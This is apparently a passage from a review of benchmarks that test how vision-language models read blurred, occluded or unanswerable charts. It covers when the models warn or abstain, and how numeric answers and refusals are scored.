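Small differences in the table are also uncertain because each entry is based on only 100 questions. An accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The same questions appear in every condition, so a better comparison would count how many answers changed, but Shin and colleagues report only the totals. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% to 61% under JPEG compression. If 12 answers changed from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If the counts were 30 and 21, it would arise by chance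 about a quarter of the time.

Random guessing would score about 20%, since each question has five statements. If GPT-4o knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, its 45% score under major Gaussian blur would mean that it knew about 31% of the answers, compared with 62.5% on clean charts. This estimate is rough because a model can often rule out some of the statements.

### Warnings and silence

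Blurred charts account for 124 of the 130 flags in the table. The models flagged 12% of the charts with major blur and under 2% of those with minor blur. They flagged only 6 of the 4,200 charts with other corruptions, and all six are in the suspicious entries.

A missing warning is more worrying when accuracy falls sharply. Gemini lost 21 points under major Gaussian noise and GPT-4o lost 15 under major pixelation, both without flagging any charts. Claude scored 75 under major JPEG compression, only one point less than on clean charts, so there was little reason for a warning.

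Flags also complicate the accuracy figures. Under major defocus blur, GPT-4o answered 54 charts correctly and flagged 20, leaving 80 unflagged. If every flagged response was wrong, the model was right on 54 of the 80 unflagged charts, or 67.5%, close to its 70% on clean charts. But a flagged response can still contain a correct answer. If all 20 did, the model was right on only 34 of the unflagged charts, or 42.5%. Shin and colleagues do not report how many flagged responses were correct, so accuracy on unflagged charts could be anywhere between 42.5% and 67.5%.

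Claude scored 45 with 25 flags under major motion blur, which gives an even wider range, from 27% to 60%. The figure would be 60% if Claude answered none of the flagged charts correctly, which would make its warnings very useful. It would be 27% if all 25 flagged answers were correct, and the warnings would then have steered users away from them. Even the favourable figures are hard to compare with accuracy on clean charts, because the charts a model doesn't flag may be easier.

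Shin and colleagues call the models overconfident, but they did not ask for probabilities or compute any, so "overconfident" in this study means that a model answered without a warning. Such a model may have been 95% or 30% sure of the statement it picked. They also write that models kept answering when people could no longer make out the chart, which would be a stronger reason to expect a warning. However, the paper gives no human scores for the damaged charts, so readers cannot check how many were unreadable.

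The question format also limits the evidence on fabricated values, because a model asked to pick a false statement never has to give a number. Shin and colleagues did find invented values in the explanations, along with misread trends and confused chart elements, and they say that damaging the charts made these errors more frequent. But they give no counts and leave a systematic study to later work.

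The CHART NOISe paper also emphasizes what it calls prompt reverse inconsistency, in which a model contradicts itself when asked first which statements are correct and then which are incorrect. Asking both questions would be a useful check, because a model that has really read the chart should give matching answers. CHART NOISe uses the second kind of question, but the paper reports no comparison of the two for the same chart.

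### Covering a small part of the chart

Shin and colleagues also tested four kinds of occlusion. For the targeted kind, which they call core occlusion, they used a text-recognition program and an image model's attention map to find important areas such as axis labels, tick marks and legends, and covered them. The other three kinds covered one continuous block, scattered grid cells or a corner. The targeted masks covered at most 7% of the image, and the others a comparable area.

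| What was covered | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Important areas | 60 | 65 | 76 |
| One block | 67 | 68 | 87 |
| Grid cells | 63 | 73 | 83 |
| A corner | 67 | 69 | 86 |

Covering important areas of a chart lowered each model's score by 10 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 8 for the other kinds of degradation. According to Shin and colleagues, the models often answered from what remained of the chart without mentioning that part was missing. The paper does not report how many times the models flagged covered areas.

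Covering seven per cent of a 1,000 by 600 pixel image could hide every number on the vertical axis, because that area equals a strip 70 pixels wide down the whole height. It would still be easy to judge which of two bars is taller, but nobody could check a statement about an exact value. A model that picked the answer marked correct for that statement would get a point for something it could not have read. A fairer test would sort the questions by whether the covered area contains something they need, and would accept a correct lower bound for a partly hidden bar.

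### CHAOS

In *CHAOS*, Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test that scored only accuracy. They took 2,500 questions from ChartQA and applied fifteen changes to each, at three severities, which makes 112,500 test cases. Ten of the changes damage the chart image, and these account for 75,000 cases. They include blur, camera shake, warping, shadows and glare, fading, speckles, paper texture, ink that spreads, and shifts that push part of the chart out of the frame. The other five changes affect only the question, by adding typing errors or substituting words.

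The severity levels come from a study with 42 people. For each kind of image damage, a participant first saw a chart at level 10, the worst, and reported whether it was readable. If it was, the participant answered a question about it. Otherwise, the next milder level appeared. Starting with the worst version kept people from remembering what the clean chart looked like.

Moured and colleagues then picked three levels for each kind of damage. The easy level is the most severe one by which at least 90% of participants had answered correctly. The middle level is where most participants first succeeded, and the hard level is the most severe one where anyone did. For warping, these were levels 3, 5 and 9, and only 4 of the 42 participants succeeded at level 9.

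This is a better basis for choosing severity levels than the settings of an image filter, but each kind of damage had its own chart and question, so the chosen levels partly reflect how hard that one question was. The fading question required people to follow one of several coloured lines, and 75% of them failed to answer correctly. Only about 2% of the ChartQA questions depend on accurate colour, and the tested models handled fading better than any other damage.

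The models' results confirm that the same level is harder for some kinds of damage than for others. InternVL2 answered 85% of the questions correctly on clean charts and 83% at the middle level of fading, but only 44% at the middle level of speckles.

The following table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ten kinds of image damage, for six of the thirteen models. ChartMoE, TinyChart and ChartAssistant are models specialised for reading charts.

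| Model | Clean | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.8 | 85.5 | 75.2 | 49.9 |
| InternVL2 8B | 85.1 | 81.0 | 67.8 | 38.7 |
| ChartMoE | 84.5 | 78.5 | 63.4 | 38.9 |
| TinyChart | 83.6 | 77.9 | 57.5 | 28.5 |
| ChartAssistant | 79.9 | 48.3 | 38.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 45.5 |

The specialised models were often nearly as accurate as the general ones on clean charts, but their accuracy fell more on damaged ones. ChartAssistant's accuracy fell by almost 32 points at the easy level, where most people could still read the chart. Accuracy on clean charts therefore doesn't reliably predict accuracy on scans.

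The scoring may partly explain GPT-4o's low score on clean charts. Numbers could be off by up to 5%, but other answers had to match the key exactly, and Moured and colleagues note that this can penalise models that write longer answers. The same rule could penalise a model for adding a warning. At least one model, LLaVA-OneVision, was also told to answer with a single word, which left it little room to say the chart was unreadable.

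To sum up a model's results, Moured and colleagues devised a robustness score. If $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on clean charts and $A_x$ the accuracy at severity $x$, both as fractions, the score is the average over the three severities of

$$1 - \frac{1 - A_x}{\left(\dfrac{A_x}{A_{\text{clean}}}\right)^2 + \dfrac{1}{A_{\text{clean}}}}$$

The paper describes a score of 1 as no loss of accuracy and a score of 0 as complete failure, but the formula gives different values. A model that gets 80% right on both clean and damaged charts scores 0.91. If it gets 80% right on clean charts and everything wrong on damaged ones, it scores 0.2. A model that starts from 60% and fails completely scores 0.4. A robustness score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that a model kept 70% of its accuracy. The accuracies at each severity are easier to interpret.

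Models can answer some CHAOS questions correctly without reading the chart. When Moured and colleagues replaced the charts with black images, four models still got 8% to 14% of the machine-written questions right, and 13% to 18% of those written by people. One question asked for the missing number in the sequence 24, _, 32, 33, 42. Most models guessed between 28 and 30, which counted as correct because it was within 5% of the expected answer, 29. Another question asked for the major cause of death in the United States, which a model can answer from general knowledge.

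Adding a black image to any corruption test is a simple way to measure how many points a model can get without seeing anything. It would also be a good place to count how often models decline to answer, but Moured and colleagues report only accuracy. They do note that when a shifted chart no longer showed the relevant value, models typically made up a plausible answer, guessed by arithmetic or relied on prior knowledge.

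### Newer models

The 2026 tests cover newer models but provide little evidence on whether those models warn their users. The main test by Cheng and colleagues has 812 questions, 330 of them about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. It applies each of the five corruptions from their pilot at three severities. For each model, they report the share of its accuracy on clean images that it kept, on average over the fifteen conditions and in the worst one.

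On those 330 questions, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same accuracy on clean images, at 71.5% and 71.8%. Gemini kept 98% of its accuracy on average and 86% in its worst condition. GPT-5.2 kept 88% on average and 72% in its worst condition, where it answered only about 51% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the highest accuracy on clean images, 78.2%, but fell to about 49% in its worst condition.

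Across all systems, average worst-case retention was 68% for charts, tables and diagrams, against 83% for documents and other text-rich images. Colour shift, which moves the red, green and blue parts of the image a few pixels apart, was one of the main reasons. At its strongest, it made several models lose more than 40% of their clean accuracy on the structured images. Charts make up 150 of the 330 questions, and the summary figures do not separate them from the tables and diagrams.

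Retention, the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps on degraded charts, can fall even when the model becomes more accurate on those charts. When Cheng and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step, its worst-case retention on these questions fell from 63% to 59%. But its clean accuracy rose from 49% to 76%, so its accuracy in the worst condition rose from about 31% to 45%. The reasoning prompt would therefore help someone who uses the model on poor scans.

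The test measures accuracy alone, and the standard prompt tells models to output only the answer. A model that follows this instruction cannot add a warning. The prompt makes scoring easier, but it would be a poor choice for testing overconfidence.

In *LongChart VQA*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on sets of several related charts. To test robustness, they kept the questions and answers fixed and altered the images in ways meant to leave them readable, such as adding noise, watermarks or blur, compressing them, or redrawing them in another style. One alteration, which they call data noise, prints misleading text beside the chart. Numerical answers had to be within 1% of the true value.

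When the models had every chart in a set, including those showing intermediate results, the accuracy of the leading model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, fell by only 0.4 points under blur, 1.1 under compression and 2.1 under data noise. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy changed by no more than 3.5 points in either direction. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano was steady under most alterations but lost 20.6 points under data noise, perhaps because it took numbers from the misleading text. That would fit Ghosh and colleagues' finding that models sometimes follow a written report over the chart.

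By contrast, when the models had only the minimum set of charts needed to answer, many scores rose after the charts were altered. Doubao-Seed-2.0-lite gained 25 points with text noise such as watermarks, and Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro gained at least 17 points under every alteration. A watermark cannot make a chart that much easier to read, so it seems more likely that the original and altered runs differed in some other way, such as the mix of questions. Xiao and colleagues do not explain the gains. Without an explanation, these figures are not evidence of robustness, and the small changes in the other setting also deserve some caution.

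This test also measures only accuracy. Models must answer with a number, a letter, or true or false, and give a short explanation. A model could put a warning in the explanation, but the results include no count of warnings. The altered charts are also supposed to stay readable, so giving an answer is nearly always appropriate. The test can therefore show which models misread slightly damaged charts, but not which ones should have abstained.

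Rehman and Shafique (2026) come closer to measuring overconfidence in *BRUCE*, although their multiple-choice questions are about chemistry and mathematics, not charts in particular. They blur, rotate and crop images and lower their contrast, then combine four measures of the resulting harm into an index. One measure, included only for models that provide a confidence, is the change in expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

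The index uses the size of that change and ignores its direction. It rises by the same amount whether blur widens a model's average gap from 20 to 30 points or narrows it from 20 to 10. A test of overconfidence should distinguish these cases and also record whether confidence was above or below accuracy.

Another part of *BRUCE* would suit charts well. Rehman and Shafique remove more and more of an image from the top, bottom, left or right and repeat the question at each step. On a bar chart, a tester could crop from the left until the axis numbers disappear. The model should then stop giving exact values, but even one that reads full charts accurately might continue.

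## Testing with values that cannot be recovered

When a model gives a wrong number for a blurred bar, it may have misread a value that was still visible, or it may have invented one. Testers can rule out a misreading by removing everything in the image that determines the value, so that any specific answer is fabricated. They also don't have to choose an error tolerance, because no number counts as close enough.

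A model that always refuses to answer would get full marks on questions about values that cannot be recovered, so a good test also needs charts that hide something a careful reader can work out.

### Building matched charts

Suppose the example chart has no data labels, a bar at 47 for March, and axis numbers at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. A tester can ask for the March value on three copies of it:

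| Copy | What the tester covers | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Nothing | About 47 |
| Inferable | 0, 40, 60 and 100 on the axis, plus two blank areas | About 47 |
| Unrecoverable | All six axis numbers | Abstention |

Two visible numbers are enough to determine a linear scale, so a reader can still get 47 from the inferable copy. The patches over blank areas make the two covered copies look equally damaged. Without them, a model could pass by abstaining whenever a chart has many patches.

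The intact copy shows whether the model can read the bar. If it answers 57 there, a wrong answer on the inferable copy is probably a misreading too. The model passes the test only if it reads the inferable copy correctly and abstains on the unrecoverable one, so a model that always answers or always abstains will fail.

A tester can easily leave a clue to the hidden value by accident. If one axis number is still visible, a reader can often estimate the value, because bars normally start at zero. A data label on another bar also reveals the scale: if April's bar is labeled 62 and March's is about three quarters as tall, March is at about 47. In a pie chart, a reader can work out a missing percentage by subtracting the others from 100. A model may also remember a published chart, so invented data is safer. Before using an item, the tester should ask a few people to try to work out the hidden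 value from the covered copy.

For the copy of the chart whose value cannot be recovered, a grader should also accept a true description without a number, such as "a little under half the height of the axis".

### Blurred text in scientific charts

Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, hid parts of real charts in this way. Their benchmark, SciFigBench, has 250 charts from 187 research preprints: 99 bar charts, 99 line plots and 52 pie charts. They tested eight models between March and May 2026, so the results don't cover later releases. (Another benchmark with the same name, *SciFigBench* (2026), came out in October and covers diagrams of research methods, not charts of data.)

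To choose what to hide, the team ran a text-recognition program on each chart and had GPT-4o propose two kinds of target: unrecoverable text, which nobody could work out from the rest of the chart, and inferable text, which a reader could still deduce, such as a number in a regular sequence on an axis. A program greyed out and heavily blurred the chosen text, and people confirmed or replaced each target. The final set has 228 charts with an unrecoverable target and 215 with an inferable one, with at least 193 charts in both groups.

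Each model then received a blurred chart and a question about the hidden text, such as "What label appears in the second legend entry?" The question did not hint that the chart was blurred. GPT-4o judged whether the response expressed any uncertainty, whether it gave a specific answer, and whether that answer was correct. In a separate run, the models described the blurred charts in their own words.

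| Model | Admitted uncertainty about unrecoverable text (direct question) | Correct answers about inferable text (direct question) | Correct statements about inferable text (description) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19% | 34% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 15% | 29% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 59% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 7% | 22% | 52% |
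| Qwen3-VL 30B | 7% | 24% | 58% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5% | 15% | 35% |

On direct questions about unrecoverable text, Gemini admitted uncertainty in about 162 of 228 cases and GPT-5.2 in about 18. That gap is far too large to be chance, and a difference in general ability does not explain it. On intact charts, GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 out of 100 for description quality and Gemini scored 90.2. GPT-5.2 answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly and Gemini answered 81%.

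In one example, the researchers blurred the label "Academic Funding". GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which is not a category in that chart, and did not mention that the label was unreadable.

### Two figures that need checking

Oamen and colleagues report that 8% of GPT-5.2's responses expressed uncertainty and 96% gave a specific answer. These figures add up to more than 100% because the judge marked the two separately, so a response like "the label is blurred but seems to be X" counts as both. Between 4% and 8% of responses must have done both, so 88% to 92% gave a specific answer without expressing uncertainty, and at most 4% expressed uncertainty without giving one.

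The paper gives no rate of specific answers for Gemini. Some of the 71% may be responses that described the label as unreadable but still included a guess. The abstract compares GPT-5.2's 96% with Gemini's 71%, but these are different measures. On the same measure, the figures are 8% for GPT-5.2 and 71% for Gemini.

The other discrepancy is in a figure caption, where the team writes that Gemini admits uncertainty 90% of the time. This is probably an error. Their results table has 71% for direct questions and 59% for descriptions. The abstract and main text also use 71%, and the 63-point gap between the two models in the conclusion is correct only if Gemini's rate is 71%.

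There is another reason to doubt the judge, GPT-4o. When people checked 120 of the models' chart descriptions, they found invented content in 30, of which GPT-4o had flagged only two. The blur questions are easier to judge, because GPT-4o is given the expected answer and told that the text is blurred. But the team does not report a human check of those judgments.

### Labels or values

Oamen and colleagues do not report how much of the blurred text was labels rather than values. The blur covered only text and left the bars, lines and slices visible. A target could be a category name, a legend entry, an axis number or a number printed on a bar.

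The unrecoverable targets seem to be mostly names. The instructions to GPT-4o specify "text elements" for unrecoverable targets and "text or numeric elements" for inferable ones, and the paper's examples of unrecoverable text are "Academic Funding" and the name of a dataset. The 8% and 71% may therefore mostly show how often these models report that a name is unreadable, and the models could behave differently with numbers.

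The inferable example from the same chart is a number printed on a bar, which a reader can estimate from the axis. The two kinds of target can therefore differ in more than whether a reader can recover them. A model could do better on inferable text because it handles numbers and names differently. It could also be bad at reading bars, which would lower its score on inferable numbers. Asking the same question about two versions of one chart avoids both problems.

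Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the specific answers about unrecoverable text were correct. Some may be lucky guesses of common labels, and others may have been recalled from the published figure or inferred from a clue left in the chart. For inferable text, the share was 14% to 66%, so the team seems to have separated the text that a reader can work out from the rest.

### Direct questions and descriptions

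GPT-5.2 expressed uncertainty about unrecoverable text in 23% of its open-ended chart descriptions, compared with 8% of its answers to direct questions. Oamen and colleagues suggest that direct questions make models more likely to give a definite answer, perhaps because their training rewards helpfulness.

Most of the other models did the opposite, admitting uncertainty more often in direct answers than in descriptions. Gemini admitted uncertainty in 59% of descriptions and 71% of direct answers, and Qwen3-VL 235B in 13% and 15%. The two smaller Qwen3-VL models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 did so in at most 3% of descriptions but 5% to 8% of direct answers. If direct questions do pressure models, the effect is clear only in GPT-5.2.

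A model describing a chart can leave out a blurred label, which it cannot do when asked about the label directly. The omission counts as a failure to admit that the label is unreadable, even though the model has invented nothing. The judge recorded whether each description mentioned the hidden element, but the paper does not report how often that happened. A low admission rate in descriptions could therefore mean either that the model left out the hidden elements or that it made up their contents.

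The same choice may explain why all eight models were more accurate about inferable text in descriptions than in direct answers. In a description, a model can mention the labels it has worked out and skip the rest. Among responses that gave a specific answer, GPT-5.2 was right 77% of the time in descriptions and 59% in direct answers, and Llama 4 was right 58% and 34% of the time.

Counting only specific answers also weakens the check on excessive refusal. A model that abstained on 214 of the 215 inferable targets and got the last one right would score 100%. The paper doesn't report how often Gemini abstained on inferable text, so it is unclear whether Gemini recognises what it can and cannot work out or is just cautious about anything blurred.

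### False premises, wrong numbers and altered captions

Even a sharp chart can't support an answer if the question assumes something false. Oamen and colleagues had GPT-4o draft three questions of this kind for each of the 250 charts, and people reviewed them. One question refers to an element that the chart doesn't have, such as a benchmark line. Another includes a wrong number, such as about 20 for a bar that is at 14. The third asks for information outside the chart, such as whether a difference is statistically significant.

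A response scored 1 if it rejected the premise or said the information was missing, 0.5 if it hedged, and 0 if it accepted the premise.

For 100 of the charts, the team also rewrote the caption to be mostly true but include two or three false claims, and asked for a description. The caption score is the share of false claims on which the description followed the image rather than the caption, counting only claims the description addressed.

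| Model | Nonexistent element | Wrong number | Information outside the chart | Altered caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
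| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

Every model did best on questions that openly asked for information outside the chart. Gemma 3 scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.17 on questions that mentioned a nonexistent element as if it were real.

GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 on false-premise questions, which ask about information outside the chart, but it expressed uncertainty about blurred text only 8% of the time. The prompts probably account for part of that difference. The prompt for the false-premise questions instructed models to state clearly if a question asked about something not in the figure. The blur questions came with no similar instruction.

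Some of the failures with wrong numbers may be misreadings. The stated values were meant to be 20% to 30% away from the true ones. For a bar at 47, that is an error of at least 9 units, which is easy to see on an axis from 0 to 100. For a bar at 4, it is about one unit, or 4 pixels on a 400-pixel axis, and a model that reads bars to within 2 or 3 units could not reliably detect it. A tester should therefore choose wrong numbers by their distance from the true value on the chart, not by percentage.

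The caption results extend Ghosh and colleagues' finding that models rely on accompanying text as a chart gets blurrier. Phi-4 followed the caption on 95% of the false claims it addressed, even though the charts here were intact. On false claims that gave a wrong value, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94, Gemini 0.95 and Qwen3-VL 235B 0.62. If a chart-reading system includes captions in its prompts, a tester should try it with a few wrong captions.

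### Data that the chart never had

The simplest way to test a model with an unrecoverable value is to leave the chart unchanged and ask about something it doesn't contain. In *ChartHal*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,062 such questions about charts from scientific preprints. The model o4-mini drafted the questions, and people corrected or discarded them.

The questions fall into four groups: 269 are about a topic unrelated to the chart; 344 are on the chart's topic but ask about a detail it doesn't show, such as a year it doesn't cover; 210 start from a statement the chart contradicts; and 239 are ordinary answerable questions. Each group includes factual, reasoning and open-ended questions.

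The missing-detail questions are the closest to asking for April's value on a chart that stops at March. These are the percentages of acceptable responses for seven of the fifteen models, from the November 2026 version of the paper:

| Model | Unrelated topic | Missing detail | False statement | Answerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 65.1 | 69.8 | 19.0 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
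| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 58.6 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 23.0 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 67.8 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.9 | 36.9 | 6.7 | 54.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.2 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 79.9 | 27.0 |
| o4-mini | 11.5 | 12.2 | 1.9 | 67.4 | 22.4 |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 13.8 | 26.5 | 0.0 | 41.8 | 21.5 |

GPT-5 mini was the best model on answerable questions but gave an acceptable response to only 16% of the missing-detail questions. As in SciFigBench, skill at reading charts did not guarantee that a model would notice when a needed detail was missing. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer raised its overall score by only 0.1 points.

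Models that refuse often have an advantage in the overall score, because more than three quarters of the questions are unanswerable. Suppose a program answered every question with "The chart has no information about this." If the grader accepted that reply for all the unrelated-topic and missing-detail questions, the program would score 613 out of 1,062, or 58%, and beat every model in the test. Its score on the answerable questions would reveal the problem, so the overall score should always appear with that column.

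The very low scores for false statements partly reflect the grading. A response got credit only if it pointed out the contradiction, so a model that ignored the false statement and read the correct value from the chart would normally fail, although it had invented nothing. These scores therefore measure whether models correct the user rather than how often they fabricate values.

People can also write questions about missing data. *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,341 real charts, including infographics and dashboards, from 99 websites. The team wrote unanswerable questions that stay close to the chart's topic, such as one about hospitalisations on a date the chart leaves out. The benchmark has 1,948 questions, 368 of them unanswerable.

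| Model | Unanswerable questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.1% | 51.4% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 53.9% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 29.0% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 9.8% | 29.1% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 7.7% | 28.7% |
| TinyChart | 0.3% | 16.3% |

These models are all from early 2025 or before, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. TinyChart and two other models specialised for charts recognised almost none of the unanswerable questions. InternVL2.5 8B did much better on unanswerable questions than on the others, which could mean that it was good at noticing missing data or that it called too many questions unanswerable. Masry and colleagues do not report how often it called answerable questions unanswerable, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

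### What the prompt allows

The same InternVL2.5 8B gave an acceptable response to only 6% of the missing-detail questions in ChartHal. The two benchmarks differ in their prompts as well as their charts and questions. ChartQAPro's prompts tell models what to answer when a question is unanswerable, while Wang and colleagues left such instructions out of ChartHal because ordinary users rarely include them.

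They measured the effect of an instruction on the unanswerable questions in CharXiv, another chart benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL 3B got 76% right with the instruction and 1.4% without it. The 7B version got 57% with the instruction and 18% without it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such instructions make models too ready to abstain, but their experiment can't show this because it used only unanswerable questions. The instruction is an easy improvement if the 3B model still answers answerable questions, but the model's 76% means little if it started refusing those too. A tester should run both kinds of question with and without the instruction.

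*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) includes both kinds in its benchmark, MM-AQA, which is not specific to charts. The benchmark has 553 items based on exam questions in science, engineering and medicine, and 1,526 based on long documents that include some pages with charts. The researchers made 942 items unanswerable by covering, blurring or removing evidence, or by rewriting the question. People checked a sample of these and confirmed that 98% of the sample could not be answered.

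With a standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable exam items, GPT-5 on 4.9% and Qwen2.5-VL 32B on 4.0%. When the prompt stated consequences for wrong answers, the rates rose to 42%, 37% and 18%. Claude's accuracy on the answerable items fell only from 61% to 60%, while GPT-5's fell from 68% to 62%. The models could evidently spot many of the unanswerable items but rarely abstained by default.

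The way the team built the test supports the same conclusion. Two vision-language models from the same families as the tested ones screened the altered items. An item entered the benchmark automatically only if both judged it unanswerable, and people reviewed the items on which the two models disagreed. Models therefore often recognised missing evidence when asked to look for it, yet answered when given only the question.

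### Ambiguous questions

MM-AQA also has results for ambiguous questions, which SciFigBench, ChartHal and ChartQAPro do not treat as a separate category. Madhusudhan and colleagues broke down the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt that warned about wrong answers and asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| What made the exam item unanswerable | Items | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| The question asks for something the image cannot show | 65 | 78.5% |
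| The question is ambiguous | 48 | 45.8% |
| Darkness, blur or bars obscure the image | 60 | 43.3% |
| Cropping or masks remove part of the image | 80 | 26.2% |

Claude abstained on 22 of the 48 ambiguous items. With so few items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 60%, so the result does not show whether ambiguity is easier or harder to notice than an obscured image.

The category also mixes different kinds of items. In some, the new wording makes two of the answer options defensible, which is ambiguity in the ordinary sense. In others, the question refers to something that isn't in the image, or its premises contradict each other. The paper doesn't separate these, so the 45.8% doesn't measure only how models handle two valid readings.

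Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that models abstain when a gap is obvious and try to answer when the evidence looks damaged but present. This fits the document items, where Claude abstained on 86% of items with missing evidence but only 38% of items with a contradictory note added. It fits the exam items with masked images less well, since one kind of mask hid at least 70% of the picture, which is an obvious gap. Exam questions often come with answer options, and Claude may have guessed from these and the question text.

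For charts, the scoring would have to change as well. MM-AQA counts a response as an abstention if it contains a phrase such as "I don't know". Under this rule, a model that gave both values for the earlier chart, which has two March bars in similar blues, would be marked as failing to abstain. A chart test should accept that answer. It should also include a copy of the chart with two clearly different colours, for which the model has to give one value.

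## Scoring numbers and refusals

Suppose an unlabelled bar chart has values from 0 to 400. One bar is at 40, and a model reads it as 47. One common scoring rule counts this answer as clearly wrong, while another gives it full marks. The rule also determines whether a model's score improves when it responds that a value is unreadable.

### Five rules for one answer

The simplest rule sets a limit on the relative error. If $t$ is the true value and $y$ is the answer, the answer is correct when

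$$\frac{|y-t|}{|t|} \le 0.05$$

Two older benchmarks, PlotQA and ChartQA, use this 5% limit. Zhang and colleagues adopted it for PlotGround, alongside their stricter limit of 2%. Reading 40 as 47 is a 17.5% error, so it fails both limits.

Mean absolute percentage error averages the relative errors of all $n$ values instead of applying a limit:

$$\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|y_i-t_i|}{|t_i|}$$

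The example answer adds an error of 17.5% to this average. The fraction is undefined when the true value is zero, so He and colleagues left those cases out when they used this measure in their pilot experiment. The measure therefore would not have penalized a model for reporting a nonzero height for an empty bar.

For ExChart-Bench, they divided by the largest absolute value in the chart, $M$, instead:

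$$\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|y_i-t_i|}{M}$$

The error is now 7 out of 400, or 1.75%. He and colleagues wanted to avoid huge penalties for invisible differences. On a chart that runs from 0 to 100, for example, reading 0.001 as 0.1 gives a relative error of 9,900%, though nobody could see the difference.

Relative Mapping Similarity scores a whole table. Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, use it to compare models. Each table becomes a set of entries, each with a row label, a column label and a value. A program pairs the model's entries with the true ones, and each pair earns

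$$s = (1-d_{\text{label}})(1-d_{\text{value}})$$

Here $d_{\text{label}}$ measures how much the spelling of the labels differs, from 0 to 1, and $d_{\text{value}}$ is the relative error. A label difference above 0.5 or a value error above 0.1 counts as 1, so the pair earns nothing. Reading 40 as 47 therefore earns nothing. If $S$ is the total credit, the table's score is

$$\frac{2S}{n_{\text{true}}+n_{\text{model}}}$$

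where $n_{\text{true}}$ and $n_{\text{model}}$ are the numbers of entries in the two tables. A model loses points both for leaving entries out and for inventing extra ones.

ParseBench-2 gives each value read from an unlabelled chart an allowance:

$$A=\max(0.01\,|t|,\;0.02\,R)$$

$R$ is the difference between the largest and smallest true values. In the example, 1% of the value is 0.4 and 2% of the range is 8, so the allowance is 8 and the answer 47 earns full credit. Beyond the allowance, credit falls linearly to zero at three times the allowance. An answer of 56 would earn half credit, and 64 would earn none. Doulcet and colleagues chose 2% because it is comparable to the human errors reported by Cleveland and McGill and by Heer and Bostock, but they did not measure how well people read the charts in their own benchmark.

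If the chart has data labels, the allowance is normally 1% of the true value or the model's answer, whichever is larger. The table below compares the rules for two bars that a model reads 7 units too high.

| Rule | 40 read as 47 | 400 read as 407 |
|---|---|---|
| Within ±5% | Wrong | Correct |
| Absolute percentage error | 17.5% | 1.75% |
| Error relative to the largest value | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Relative Mapping Similarity, credit for the value | 0 | 0.98 |
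| ParseBench-2, unlabelled chart | 1 | 1 |
| ParseBench-2, labelled chart | 0 | 0.64 |

### Matching the rule to the use

Relative error matters most to someone who calculates with the individual values. If sales rose from 40 to 60, they grew by 50%, but someone who reads the first bar as 47 would calculate growth of 28%.

Scoring answers with a 5% tolerance is a poor measure of how well a model sees the chart. If the axis spans 400 units over 400 pixels, each pixel is one unit. The tolerance then allows an error of 0.2 pixels for a bar at 4, which is finer than the image can show, and 20 pixels for a bar at 400. A model's score will therefore depend heavily on how many short bars the test includes.

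Dividing by the largest value treats short and tall bars alike and makes charts with different units comparable, but it can hide serious errors in small values. On the example chart, a model could report every bar below 20 as zero without any error above 5%.

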